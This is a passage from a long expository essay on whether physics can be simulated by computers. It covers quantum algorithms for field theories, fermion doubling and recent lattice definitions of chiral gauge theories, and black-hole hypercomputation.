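For weak interactions, the error from the grid is proportional to a². Making the error 100 times smaller thus takes a grid 10 times finer, which has 1,000 times as many points in three dimensions. The number of gates grows as follows when the permitted error ε shrinks:

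| Space dimensions | Number of gates grows as | Cost of ten times the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/ε)^1.5 | about 32 times as many gates |
| 2 | (1/ε)^2.376 | about 240 times |
| 3 | (1/ε)^5.5 | about 320,000 times |

The short version of the paper gave an exponent of 3.564 for three dimensions. All of these scalings are polynomial, as are those with energy and the number of particles. The algorithm also covers strong interactions in one and two dimensions, where no efficient classical method is known. It is still far from practical. Preskill estimated in 2018 that even a 32 by 32 grid would need thousands of error-corrected qubits and millions of gates.

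### Which steps have proofs

The bounds on the field values are proved for any interaction strength, but other parts of the analysis use physicists' usual approximations. To estimate how slowly to switch on the interaction, Jordan, Lee and Preskill treated a localised particle as if it had a definite energy, and used a traditional formula instead of the weaker bound that mathematicians have proved.

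This gap does not affect the physical thesis. On a finite grid with finitely many field values, the Hamiltonian is a finite matrix, so a Turing machine with unlimited time could compute the interacting vacuum and the incoming particle states directly from it, without switching on the interaction.

The error due to the grid matters much more, and part of it is easy to calculate. The grid replaces the slope of the field by a difference between neighbours, so a wave that is 63 grid spacings long gets a squared momentum that is too small by about 0.08 per cent. Interactions add further errors. Jordan, Lee and Preskill estimated these by treating the grid theory as the continuum theory plus a series of extra interactions that shrink as the grid gets finer. For weak interactions, they calculated the leading terms. For strong interactions, they argued that the errors still shrink as some power of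 a, but they could not calculate the coefficients, so a program could not determine how fine a grid to use.

Perturbation theory, the usual way to calculate collisions, can't close this gap. It expresses each result as a sum of powers of the interaction strength g, and the sum eventually diverges. A simple series with the same defect is

1 − g + 2g² − 6g³ + 24g⁴ − ...

where the number multiplying gᵏ is k factorial. For g = 0.1, the terms shrink until about the tenth, which is 0.00036, and then grow without limit. Adding up the first few terms gives roughly three correct digits, and adding more makes the result worse. The thesis demands any accuracy that the user requests.

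There is a way to extract more from some series of this kind, called Borel summation. One divides each term by its factorial, adds up the resulting series, which is 1/(1 + gt) in this example, and undoes the division with an integral:

∫ e⁻ᵗ/(1 + gt) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

For g = 0.1 this is 0.91563..., and a program can calculate it to any number of digits. Mathematicians have proved that Borel summation recovers certain averages of products of field values in φ⁴ theory with one or two space dimensions. Those averages refer to a version of the theory in which time behaves like another direction of space, so obtaining collision probabilities from them would take more work. A program would also need explicit constants for the error bounds.

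### The computing power of a field

Nielsen's version of the problem also requires that the theory allow someone to build the universal computer. *BQP-completeness of Scattering in Scalar Quantum Field Theory* (Jordan, Krovi and colleagues, 2017) describes a design for a quantum computer in an imaginary world with one dimension of space, where the only physics is φ⁴ theory and external fields that an experimenter controls.

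One external field creates pairs of neighbouring wells that can each trap a particle. Each pair holds one particle, which represents 0 or 1 according to its state in the pair. To change a single qubit, the experimenter moves its two wells closer together so that the particle can tunnel between them. To make two qubits interact, the experimenter brings wells from neighbouring pairs together. A second external field creates the particles from the vacuum at the start. It oscillates at a frequency chosen to create one particle in each pair. Adding another would take a slightly different frequency, because particles in the same well interact. At the end, the same process in reverse removes the particle from every qubit that is back at 0. The probability that no particles remain is then the probability that the computation ends with all qubits at 0.

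Predicting whether this probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3, given that it is one or the other, is therefore at least as hard as any problem in BQP. A quantum computer can also solve this problem in polynomial time using the simulation algorithm, so the problem is BQP-complete. By this measure, φ⁴ theory in one dimension has the same computational power as a quantum computer, as the quantum extended thesis predicts. The construction is not fully rigorous, because it assumes that low-order perturbation theory remains reliable when the external fields vary in time.

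*Quantum Algorithms for Fermionic Quantum Field Theories* (Jordan, Lee and Preskill, 2014) extended the φ⁴ algorithm to a theory of fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons and quarks, in one space dimension. The topological theories that Freedman, Kitaev and Wang studied are simpler because they have a finite list of amplitudes for a given number of particles, so neither infinity arises. Aaronson wrote in 2011 that these were the only field theories whose computing power anyone had analyzed in detail before the φ⁴ algorithm.

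Massless particles are harder to simulate. Preskill warned that switching on an interaction would produce many long-wavelength photons, since creating them takes almost no energy. He suggested asking only questions whose answers such photons don't affect.

### Which theories survive the limit

A program can approximate a continuum theory only if that theory exists. In the 1950s Arthur Wightman and others listed the properties that a relativistic quantum field theory must have, and from the 1970s mathematicians constructed interacting theories that have them. These theories include φ⁴ theory in two and three spacetime dimensions (one or two of space), where the grid versions converge to an interacting theory if one adjusts m₀ correctly.

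In five or more spacetime dimensions, the limit exists but the particles do not interact, which physicists call triviality. The four-dimensional case, which matches the number of dimensions in our world, remained open until 2021, when Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that φ⁴ theory is trivial there too.

A rough formula shows how the interaction disappears. In four spacetime dimensions, the strength λ that an experimenter would measure at low energy is about

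λ = λ₀ / (1 + 0.019 λ₀ ln(1/ma)).

However large λ₀ is, λ can't exceed about 53/ln(1/ma). This limit is 7.6 if the grid spacing a is a thousandth of 1/m, the natural length for a particle of mass m, and 1.3 if a is 10⁻¹⁸ of 1/m. The limit falls to zero as the spacing does, so λ must also go to zero.

The theory is still useful in four dimensions if the grid spacing stays above zero, but the spacing then limits how precise its predictions can be. If λ is 7.6, the grid can't be finer than about a thousandth of 1/m, and different grids of that size give answers that differ by roughly one part in a million. The theory therefore doesn't determine an answer to ten digits. To test the thesis on such a theory, one has to either limit the accuracy requested or treat one particular grid as the law of nature. The second choice makes the thesis much easier to prove, because a bounded region of the grid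 has finitely many variables.

Physicists do expect an interacting continuum limit for the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons, because its interaction becomes weaker at short distances. The theory belongs to a family called Yang–Mills theories. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000 is to prove that such a limit exists for pure Yang–Mills theories in four dimensions and that their lightest particles have mass. Preskill wrote in 2018 that the existence of the full theory of the strong force was unsettled, "though we physicists have no particular reason to doubt it".

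### A limit is not enough

A proof that a theory's continuum limit exists would not establish the physical thesis for that theory, because the limit could still be uncomputable, as the limit of Specker's sequence is. Such proofs often use a compactness argument, which shows that the grid values of some quantity stay within fixed bounds, so the values on some sequence of ever finer grids must converge. The argument doesn't show how quickly they converge.

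One reader of Aaronson's post argued that this should not be a worry, because a real experiment has finite size, duration and energy, and so can probe only finitely many of a field's variables. This is a good reason to expect the thesis to hold, but it is incomplete. Finitely many variables may be enough for each experiment and permitted error, but a single program must also be able to calculate how many are enough in each case.

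In practice, physicists calculate a quantity on several grids and extrapolate. Supercomputer calculations for the strong force have reproduced the measured masses of the proton and many other particles this way. Their success is evidence that the errors shrink smoothly, as Wilson's ideas predict, and that results don't change abruptly on finer grids, as they can at large sizes in the spectral gap materials. It does not prove this for every process the theory allows.

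The missing theorem would give an explicit bound on the difference between the grid and the continuum, covering all collisions up to a given energy at the interaction strengths found in nature. With such a bound, a program could choose its grid, field cutoff and region from the requested accuracy, then compute the result using the matrix argument. Judging by Jordan, Lee and Preskill's estimates, the bound would probably shrink as a power of the grid spacing. The Standard Model would also need a grid version, which is difficult to construct because the theory treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently.

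## Whether the Standard Model can be put on a computer

For half a century, physicists could not build a satisfactory grid version of the whole Standard Model. The main obstacle was the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay.

### Left and right

A massless particle is right-handed if its spin points along its direction of motion and left-handed if its spin points the opposite way. A particle with mass has no fixed handedness, because an observer who overtakes it sees its motion reversed. Its quantum field still has left-handed and right-handed parts, though. Chien-Shiung Wu's 1956 experiments showed that the weak force favours left-handed particles, and in the Standard Model it acts only on the left-handed parts of the fields. Physicists call a theory chiral if its forces distinguish left from right in this way.

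The two parts also differ in hypercharge, a quantity related to electric charge. In units where the smallest value is 1, the left-handed electron has hypercharge −3 and the right-handed electron has −6. The difference matters because all three forces of the Standard Model obey a principle called gauge invariance. For hypercharge, this means that the phase of a particle's amplitude at each point is a matter of convention. If we multiply the amplitude of each particle with hypercharge q by e^(iqα), where α can vary from point to point, and adjust the hypercharge field to compensate, the predictions must not change.

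On a grid, the hypercharge field is a phase on each link between neighbouring points. The phase converts the convention at one end of the link into the convention at the other. The weak and strong fields are small matrices on the links. Multiplying the four hypercharge phases around a square of the grid gives a number that doesn't depend on the conventions. This number measures the field through the square and equals 1 if there is no field.

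### Doubling in one dimension

The simplest chiral particle lives on a line and moves only to the right. In units where c and ħ are 1, its energy equals its momentum p, and its equation of motion contains the slope of its amplitude ψ. On a grid with spacing a, the natural replacement for the slope is the difference between the two neighbours, [ψ(x + a) − ψ(x − a)]/2a. For a wave with momentum p, this changes the energy from p to

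E = sin(pa)/a.

The formula is accurate for long waves. At pa = 0.1, the energy it gives is 0.17 per cent too low. But sin(pa)/a is zero at p = π/a as well as at p = 0. The wave with p = π/a takes the values 1, −1, 1, −1, … at successive points, so its values at the two neighbours of any point are equal and their difference is zero, as it is for a constant wave.

A particle's velocity is the slope of its energy as a function of momentum. Here the slope is cos(pa), which is 1 at p = 0 and −1 at p = π/a. Waves with momentum close to π/a therefore describe a second particle, which has the same charge and equally low energy but moves to the left. A finer grid doesn't remove this particle, because the second zero of the energy just moves to a higher momentum.

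Physicists call this fermion doubling. It happens in each of the four spacetime dimensions, so one left-handed particle becomes 2⁴ = 16 particles. *Lattice Chiral Fermions*, a 1995 review, explains that the 16 combine into eight ordinary particles, each with a left-handed and a right-handed part, so the theory is no longer chiral.

A cleverer formula for the slope doesn't help. Waves with momentum p and p + 2π/a take the same values at every grid point, so the energy is really a function on a circle. A continuous curve on a circle that crosses zero on the way up must cross it again on the way down. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved a general version of this around 1981. Their theorem concerns fermions that don't interact with each other, under three main assumptions:

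- The law is the same at every grid point.
- The law is local, so the influence of one point on another falls off quickly with distance. (This makes the energy curve smooth.)
- Left-handed and right-handed particles have separately conserved numbers, and the corresponding symmetry acts on each grid point by itself.

Under these conditions, left-handed and right-handed particles always come in pairs with the same charges.

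Kenneth Wilson avoided doubling by giving up the third assumption. He added a mass that depends on momentum, (1 − cos pa)/a, which is zero at p = 0 and 2/a at p = π/a. On a fine grid, this makes the unwanted particles too heavy to matter. But a mass couples the left-handed part of a field to the right-handed part. For an electron, changing the phase convention multiplies these parts by e^(−3iα) and e^(−6iα), so the coupling changes too, which violates gauge invariance. Wilson's method works for the strong force, which acts equally on both parts, but it fails for the weak force and hypercharge.

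### The argument that the universe is not a computation

The physicist David Tong used doubling in a lecture to argue that the universe can't be a computer simulation. The laws of physics are chiral, and the standard way to put a quantum field on a computer destroys chirality. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?* (2024), Aaronson replied that the argument runs together questions that have little to do with each other:

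1. Can known methods simulate the known laws of physics?
2. Can a Turing machine simulate every physical process?
3. Is somebody outside our universe running it as a simulation?

Doubling bears directly only on the first question. Even if grids had proved useless for the Standard Model, some other kind of program might have worked. A universe can also be computable without anyone computing it, just as space can be curved without sitting inside a larger flat space.

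Aaronson's reply seems right, and Tong may well agree with it, since he soon told his audience that the claim was "clickbait" for a lecture about doubling. But the lecture drew attention to a real gap, because in 2024 physicists had ways to deal with doubling but no proof that any of them always works. Perturbation theory, their main tool for the weak force, gives series that eventually diverge. The Standard Model therefore had no complete mathematical definition, so a simulator had nothing exact to match. The physical thesis had not been refuted for this theory, but it was not yet a precise claim.

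### Where the second particle comes from

The physical cause of doubling explains why only some chiral theories can exist on a grid. Suppose an electric field pushes right-moving particles along a line, so that their momenta steadily increase. In the vacuum of a fermion theory, all states of negative energy are full. As the momenta rise, full states pass through zero energy, and each becomes a new right-moving particle. In the continuum, the supply of negative-energy states never runs out, so the field creates charge from nothing, which physicists call an anomaly.

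A finite grid has finitely many states, so its total charge can't change. As the momenta move around the circle, a full state rises through zero energy at p = 0 while an empty one sinks through zero at p = π/a. The empty state leaves a left-moving hole, and the opposite charge of this second particle keeps the total the same.

A chiral theory can avoid doubling only if the charge gained by particles moving one way equals the charge lost by those moving the other way. On a line, an electric field creates or removes particles of charge q at a rate proportional to q, and each carries charge q, so the squares of the charges must have the same sum for left-movers and right-movers. The smallest interesting example is the 3-4-5-0 model, which has left-movers with charges 3 and 4 and right-movers with charges 5 and 0. It meets the condition because 9 + 16 = 25 + 0.

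In three space dimensions, the corresponding condition is that the cubes of the hypercharges add up to zero when every particle is written in left-handed form. The quarks of one colour have hypercharges −4, 2, 1 and 1, whose cubes add up to −54, so the three colours contribute −162. The leptons, which include the electron and neutrino, have hypercharges 6, −3 and −3, and contribute 216 − 27 − 27 = 162. The Standard Model therefore satisfies the condition, though quarks alone or leptons alone would not.

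### A Hamiltonian for hypercharge

*Chiral lattice gauge theories from symmetry disentanglers* (Thorngren, Preskill and Fidkowski, January 2026) proposes a way to use this cancellation directly. The standard recipe for adding a force to a grid theory works if the corresponding symmetry acts on each grid point separately. But chiral symmetries can exist on a grid if they involve several points at once. For example, the number of times the angle winds round along a row of angles depends on the differences between neighbours, so a symmetry built from that number can't act point by point.

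Thorngren and colleagues looked for a "symmetry disentangler", a fixed number of rounds of reversible operations that make the symmetry act point by point. Each operation acts on a few neighbouring points, and together they leave the system's energies unchanged. They found a disentangler for the 3-4-5-0 model and obtained a version of the model on a grid that they could solve exactly.

They also found one for the hypercharges of the Standard Model, by splitting each family of particles into groups of four. Each group's charges combine the patterns (1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Adding −3 times the first pattern to −1 times the second gives the quark charges (−4, 2, 1, 1), and adding 3 times each gives the lepton charges (6, 0, −3, −3). The leptons fit only if they include an extra neutrino with no charge at all. It is unclear whether this requirement is a technicality or a hint about nature.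 The method doesn't cover every theory whose anomalies cancel. For example, anomalies cancel for five particles with charges 1, 5, 9, −7 and −8, but five particles can't be split into groups of four.

The method places the fermions on one face of a slab with an extra dimension. The argument that the other face contributes no unwanted light particles is partly heuristic. Thorngren and colleagues treated only hypercharge this way and did not construct the full Standard Model.

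### The phase problem

The October result covers all three forces, but it uses imaginary time. The phase of a quantum state of energy E changes as e^(−iEt). Replacing t by −iτ gives e^(−Eτ), which shrinks instead of rotating. Time then behaves like a fourth direction of space, and the grid covers all four directions. Predictions become weighted averages over all the ways of assigning phases or matrices to the links. Each assignment's weight is a positive number from the force fields times a determinant from the fermions.

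Earlier work had solved the doubling problem in this setting. One forms a matrix H from Wilson's operator and replaces each eigenvalue of H with its sign, +1 or −1. The resulting "overlap operator" gives a massless particle at momentum 0 and a mass of order 1/a at the fifteen unwanted momenta. Martin Lüscher showed in 1998 that it has an exact but modified chiral symmetry, in which the handedness of a field at one point also depends on nearby points. The Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem doesn't apply because this symmetry doesn't act on each point separately.

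The modified handedness also depends on the force fields. The fermion determinant is calculated from a list of basis vectors for the left-handed fields, and a different basis multiplies the determinant by a phase. If the same basis worked for every assignment of links, the phase would cancel out of all predictions. But the left-handed fields change with the links, so the basis has to change too, and its phase can vary from one assignment to another. Two assignments that each have weight 1 contribute 2 together, but if a different choice of phase turns the second weight into −1, they contribute 0. The choice of phases therefore has to be specified, and it must be smooth, local and gauge invariant.

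A natural rule carries a basis from one assignment to the next, but the basis can return from a closed loop of assignments with a different phase. Similarly, an arrow carried from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way along the equator and back to the Pole, without being turned, comes back rotated by 90 degrees. A correct choice of bases has to compensate for this phase change on every loop.

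Lüscher achieved this in 1999 for forces like electromagnetism, whose links are phases, by gradually shrinking the field to zero. His construction works only while the field strength through every square stays small. It fails for the weak and strong forces because shrinking their potential can increase the field strength, which has one part proportional to the potential and another proportional to its square. If these parts are 10 and −10, the field strength is 0, but halving the potential changes them to 5 and −2.5, so the field strength rises to 2.5.

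### Comparing finer and finer grids

Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, found another way to fix the phases. His method has four steps:

1. Start with the links of the original grid and build a smooth field that fills the space between its points. This requires the product of the links around every square to lie within some small distance ε of 1. Physicists call such fields admissible.
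2. Read off the links of finer grids from the smooth field, with spacings of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on of the original.
3. Compare each grid with the next. Craig proved that the definition of handedness on one can change smoothly into the definition on the other, because no eigenvalue of H passes through zero on the way. The comparison gives the ratio of the phases that a loop produces on the two grids.
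4. Multiply the ratios together. If the phases on successive grids are φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, then (φ₀/φ₁)(φ₁/φ₂)...(φₙ₋₁/φₙ) = φ₀/φₙ. As the grids get finer, φₙ tends to 1, so the product tends to φ₀, which is the phase on the original grid that has to be compensated.

The finer grids are used only to calculate the phase, and the theory stays on the original grid. Convergence is the hard part. Each refinement multiplies the number of points by 3⁴ = 81, so the contribution of each point must shrink faster than the number of points grows. It does because the largest terms cancel, for the same algebraic reason that the anomaly cancels.

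Craig first did this for a larger symmetry called SU(5), into which the fifteen left-handed fields of one family fit, and then restricted the links to those of the Standard Model. The same construction covers three families without extra work. It leaves one constant phase undetermined for each separate class of admissible fields. These phases correspond to parameters that physicists already expected the theory to have.

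Craig is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI. He proposed the strategy of refinement, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra led the work on the final proof. Astra also formalised the mathematics in the proof checker Lean, which accepted all sixteen modules. AI agents separately reviewed whether the formal statements match the ones in the paper. Two other checks address mistakes Lean couldn't catch, such as a definition that doesn't capture the intended physics. One is a two-dimensional version, where the phases can be compared with direct calculations. The other is a second construction that works in the opposite order. It agrees with the first up to local terms, which is as much agreement as physicists expect.

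OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* calls the result a "candidate" definition. The word is apt because, although the theorem about the grid is proved, nobody has shown that the grid theory approaches the textbook Standard Model as the spacing shrinks.

### Fermions without a grid

Doubling arises only when fermions are put on a grid. In *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions*, Hsu (2026) therefore puts only the force fields and the Higgs field on the grid. He fills the gaps with Craig's smooth field and lets ordinary continuum fermions move through it. Gerard 't Hooft and others had proposed versions of this idea, and Hsu had published one in 1995.

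The new version also includes the couplings between fermions and the Higgs field, which give quarks and electrons their masses. These couplings produce infinities, but only in the first four orders, because each additional factor of the Higgs field makes a calculation less sensitive to short distances. After subtracting the infinities, Hsu obtained a finite, gauge-invariant theory under stated mathematical conditions, with the grid spacing and volume held fixed.

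Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, reached the same basic construction independently. It works for any chiral theory whose anomalies cancel, and in any number of dimensions. The fermion factor is

|det D| × exp(−iπη),

where D is the operator in the equation of the left-handed fermions. The number η comes from extending the field into a fifth dimension. Roughly speaking, it counts the positive eigenvalues of a five-dimensional operator minus the negative ones. The extension can be done in many ways, and they all give the same phase exactly when the anomalies cancel.

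In the last section of his paper, Witten asks whether a computer could evaluate this. A finite grid has finitely many links, and each can take only a bounded range of values, so the average over their values is an ordinary integral in finitely many dimensions. Filling in the smooth field means solving finitely many standard equations. To calculate the fermion factor, the computer must then put the fermions on a grid after all, which might seem to bring doubling back.

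Fermion doubling does not prevent the computation, because the computer can work with the squares of operators. The size of the determinant depends only on the Dirac operator D multiplied by its conjugate, which contains second derivatives. On a grid with spacing a, the usual second derivative turns p² into 2(1 − cos pa)/a². This is zero at p = 0 but 4/a² at p = π/a, so no second particle appears. The determinant's phase depends on the eigenvalues of a five-dimensional operator, which can also be found from its square. The square doesn't give their signs, so the computer finds each sign by applying the original operator to the corresponding eigenvector. The phase is ill-defined where the determinant vanishes, but the size times the phase is smooth there. A program can therefore return 0 whenever the determinant's size is smaller than the permitted error, without having to decide whether it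 is exactly zero.

This is the most direct support the 2026 results give the physical thesis. For a chosen volume, grid spacing and set of couplings, a program can in principle calculate the theory's averages in imaginary time to any accuracy. For the Higgs couplings, the claim also depends on Hsu's conditions.

In practice the calculation is infeasible with known methods. A grid with only four points in each direction has 256 points and 1,024 links, and each link takes 12 numbers to specify, so the integral has 12,288 dimensions. Trying ten values of each number would take 10¹²²⁸⁸ evaluations. Physicists simulating the strong force avoid this with Monte Carlo methods, which pick assignments at random with probability proportional to their weights. These methods need positive weights, and the weights of a chiral theory are complex. One can ignore the phases when sampling and put them back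 into the average, but the contributions then nearly cancel. If the average phase factor is one in a million, it takes about 10¹² samples just to distinguish it from zero.

### Chiral theories on a line

In one space dimension, physicists can already avoid the problem of complex weights by working with a Hamiltonian in real time. Lootens and Singh (2026) did this for the 3-4-5-0 model in *Simulating a chiral gauge theory*. They first rewrote the fermions as angles, a trick specific to one dimension. An angle has infinitely many states, so they replaced each with a register of N² states in a way that still cancels the anomalies exactly. With N = 6, each grid point has two registers of 36 states.

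They then computed the ground state with a tensor network, a compressed list of amplitudes that works well when distant parts of a system are only moderately entangled. Theory predicts that the model has one kind of massless particle at long distances, which means a number called the central charge should be 1. They found 1.002. They also measured two exponents that describe how correlations weaken with distance. In a theory of this type, the exponents should multiply to 1/4 however strongly the particles interact. The measured values, 0.967 and 0.262, multiply to 0.253.

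Cohen, Farnsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Chiral Gauge Theory on a Computer*, calculated the energy levels of the same model on a laptop without using a grid. They put the theory on a circle, wrote the Hamiltonian in terms of states of free fermions, and discarded the states above an energy cutoff. This approach keeps chirality exact, but gauge invariance becomes the difficulty. They preserved it by keeping one representative of each set of equivalent states. Each doubling of the cutoff reduced the error in the energy differences by a factor of about eight. The result supports Aaronson's point that a failure of grid methods would not have shown that computers can't simulate the theory.

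Both calculations benefit from features that don't carry over to three dimensions. The model has an exact solution to compare with, and tensor networks are much more efficient in one spatial dimension. Cohen and colleagues call the extension to higher dimensions and to forces like the strong force "nontrivial".

### From imaginary time to real time

The constructions of Craig, Hsu and Witten don't directly describe a particle collision, which happens in real time. They give averages in imaginary time, which are sums of terms like e^(−Eτ), one for each energy level. Physicists can read off the masses of particles from these averages, but recovering the real-time phases e^(−iEt) means separating the terms, and the high-energy terms shrink quickly as τ grows. At τ = 10, a level with energy 1 contributes about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a level with energy 2 about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The thesis allows unlimited precision,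 so these small contributions would not be an obstacle in principle if it were certain that the averages come from a Hamiltonian.

Reflection positivity is the standard test of whether a theory has a Hamiltonian. The test uses the product of any quantity that depends on the fields at positive imaginary times and its mirror image at negative times. In a theory with a Hamiltonian, the average of this product is the squared length of a quantum state, so it can't be negative.

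Lu and Shao (2026), in *On reflection positivity of lattice chiral fermions*, proved that the overlap fermions used in Craig's construction fail this test at any finite spacing, even without forces. Reflection positivity would require choosing a left-handed field at every momentum so that the field varies smoothly and is never zero. The geometry rules this out, much as it rules out combing the hair on a ball flat everywhere. So the usual method of reconstructing a Hamiltonian is unavailable.

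This may not matter. Lu and Shao point out that many grid versions of the strong force in practical use also lack reflection positivity, but their results agree with experiment. The property might also emerge as the grid spacing shrinks. Lu and Shao's proof doesn't cover theories with continuum fermions, and Hsu proved a form of reflection positivity for a modified version of his theory without the Higgs couplings.

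The alternative is to start from a Hamiltonian. Grabowska (2026), in *Lattice Hamiltonians for Chiral Gauge Theories*, describes one for a class of forces that includes the weak and strong forces. As in the January proposal, the chiral fermions live on one face of a slab and their mirror-image partners on the other. The interior works like the insulating layer of a capacitor and keeps the two faces almost independent. When a change in the force field pumps a fermion off the near face, the interior stores it, so it never reaches the far face. Grabowska tested this numerically for fixed force fields. When the fields can respond to the particles, one part of the Hamiltonian can become negative without limit, and this defect still has to be removed.

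To get from a Hamiltonian to a polynomial-time quantum algorithm, researchers would also have to show how to prepare the incoming particles and how the number of gates grows with accuracy, as Jordan, Lee and Preskill did for φ⁴ theory. *Particle Physics Driven by Quantum Technology*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers have yet to establish how the resources scale even for grid versions of gauge theories in general. The 2026 results therefore do not change the status of the quantum extended thesis.

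### How fine the grid can be

No one has proved that the predictions of any of these constructions approach a limit as the grid gets finer, and none has a known computable bound on the remaining error. Physicists expect a limit to exist for the weak force, as for the strong force, because both get weaker at short distances. Witten uses this weakening to argue that restricting the theory to admissible fields makes no difference in the limit. The product of the links around a typical square differs from 1 by roughly g, the strength of the force at that spacing, so as the grid gets finer and g shrinks, nearly every field becomes admissible.

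Hypercharge, by contrast, grows stronger at shorter distances. Its strength is already about 0.36 at the energies where experimenters measure it, so a typical square deviates from 1 by something like a tenth. The estimates in Craig's proof require ε to be less than about 1/5,000. A grid restricted that tightly seems to allow only a hypercharge force much weaker than the real one. This limit may come from the estimates rather than the construction, since such bounds are often far from the best possible, and Craig lists improving them as future work.

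A more basic problem would remain even with better estimates. Let α be g²/4π. In the usual first approximation, the strength of hypercharge at energy E is given by

1/α = 98 − 1.09 ln(E/E₀),

where E₀ is 9.1 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts. The right-hand side falls to zero at about 10⁵⁰ electronvolts, where the force would become infinitely strong. The formula assumes a weak force, so it fails before that point and can't prove that no continuum limit exists. But the same kind of formula correctly predicted that φ⁴ theory loses its interaction in four dimensions. If hypercharge behaves similarly, a grid theory can reproduce the measured strength only if its spacing stays above roughly 10⁻⁵⁷ metres.

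The Higgs field may set a limit at a much lower energy. *Lattice Chiral Fermions*, written before anyone had measured the Higgs boson's mass, predicted that triviality would make the Higgs part of the Standard Model only an approximation to some deeper theory. With the measured masses, the heavy top quark makes the Higgs field's self-interaction weaken as the energy rises. Standard calculations suggest that it turns negative around 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ electronvolts, although it could stay positive given the uncertainty in the top quark's mass. If this φ⁴ term is negative, the field can lower its energy without limit by growing, so a simple grid theory with a spacing fine enough to reach those energies would have no ground state.

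As with φ⁴ theory in four dimensions, a smallest spacing would limit what "any accuracy" can mean. If the effect of the grid again shrinks as the square of the spacing, then for a collision at the Large Hadron Collider, with an energy of 1.3 × 10¹³ electronvolts, a limit at 10¹⁹ electronvolts leaves an uncertainty of about one part in 10¹², and a limit at 10⁵⁰ leaves about one part in 10⁷⁴. Measurements at colliders rarely reach more than five digits, so this restriction has no practical effect. But the physical thesis is about nature, and any digits beyond those the Standard Model can define depend on whatever physics replaces it at shorter distances, including gravity.

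## Gravity and the limits of computation

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, two clocks that part and meet again can disagree about how much time has passed. Someone could leave a computer running, travel fast enough, and return one year older to find that the computer has worked for a thousand years. This doesn't threaten the physical thesis, because a Turing machine could do the same calculation by taking longer. The thesis would be threatened only if the computer could run for an infinite time while a finite time passed for the traveller.

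### A computer that runs for ever

Some solutions of Einstein's equations are called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth. They contain a path along which a clock would tick for ever, and an event p that light from every point of that path can reach. An observer who starts near the clock can travel to p in a finite time.

The most realistic example is a rotating black hole. It has two horizons, at

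r₊ = m + √(m² − a²) and r₋ = m − √(m² − a²),

where m stands for its mass and a for its spin, both expressed as lengths. Take a hole ten million times as heavy as the Sun that spins at 80 per cent of the maximum rate. Then m is about 15 million kilometres, and the horizons are at about 24 million and 6 million kilometres. A freely falling observer gets from the outer horizon to the inner one in roughly a minute.

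Etesi and Németi (2002), in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, use a hole like this to decide whether any given program halts:

1. The observer and the computer start together outside the hole. They agree on the program, its input and a coded signal, and the observer keeps a copy of the program.
2. The computer stays in a stable circular orbit and runs the program. If the program halts, the computer sends the signal into the hole. Otherwise it sends nothing.
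3. The observer falls through the outer horizon towards the inner one.
4. At the inner horizon, the computer's whole infinite future lies in the observer's past. Any signal the computer ever sends has arrived by then.
5. If a signal has come, the program halts, and the observer can run the copy to get its output. If none has come, the program never halts.

Both travellers are in free fall, so neither feels any acceleration. The computer is an ordinary one whose calculations never speed up, yet the pair can do what the imaginary accelerating machine does. With two kinds of signal, they could also settle harder questions, such as whether one program halts while another runs for ever.

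The black hole has to rotate or carry an electric charge. Otherwise, the observer hits the central singularity, where general relativity breaks down, and any signal the computer sends too late never reaches them. In a rotating black hole, the singularity is a ring, which the observer can avoid.

### Objections and replies

In the 1990s the philosophers John Earman and John Norton pointed out problems with the signal, as Stannett notes. The observer receives within a minute everything that the computer sends over an infinite time, so the light arrives blueshifted to higher energies. A steady beam would deliver infinite energy. Etesi and Németi reply that their computer sends only one short signal, whose energy remains finite.

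Their reply deals with the total energy, but a late signal is still a problem. For the hole described above, every 66 seconds of delay multiplies the signal's energy by about 2.7 and divides the time the observer has left before the inner horizon by the same factor. If the computer sends its signal two hours after the observer falls in, the signal arrives less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, before the observer reaches the inner horizon. Physicists have no tested theory of anything shorter. A signal sent after a day would arrive with roughly 10⁵⁷⁰ times its original energy. So if the Planck time is a real limit, this machine detects only programs that halt within about two hours, and the observer could have learned as much by waiting beside the computer.

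Etesi and Németi suggest that the observer could keep retuning a clock to measure shorter and shorter intervals. They use an estimate by the physicist Y. Jack Ng that a clock running for a time D has an error of at least the cube root of D × (Planck time)². By that formula, however, the error is at least as large as the remaining time when one Planck time is left. They concede that the scheme might fail if time has a smallest unit, and that the hole might evaporate through quantum effects. A hole of this size would take roughly 10⁸⁸ years to evaporate, so evaporation matters much less than the two hours.

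Earman also worried about false signals. Events outside the hole don't determine what happens at and beyond the inner horizon, and light from a singularity there might imitate the computer's message. Etesi and Németi answer that the observer can calculate from a signal's arrival time how long the program would have run before halting. The observer can then run a copy of the program for that long and discard the signal if the copy hasn't halted. This works for finitely many false signals if the observer can measure time accurately enough.

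The inner horizon may also be unstable, because it amplifies any small disturbance, such as a little light falling in from outside, until the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Etesi and Németi cite calculations by Amos Ori that the damage would be slight. In a hole of ten million solar masses that formed a million years ago, an object crossing the horizon would change its length by at most one part in 10⁵⁵. But later work has shown that typical disturbances leave the geometry there too rough for Einstein's equations in their usual form, which involve second derivatives. Roger Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture holds that the past determines the future in every physically reasonable spacetime. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) explains that every Malament–Hogarth spacetime violates that condition. If the conjecture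 is right, these spacetimes are only unstable special cases.

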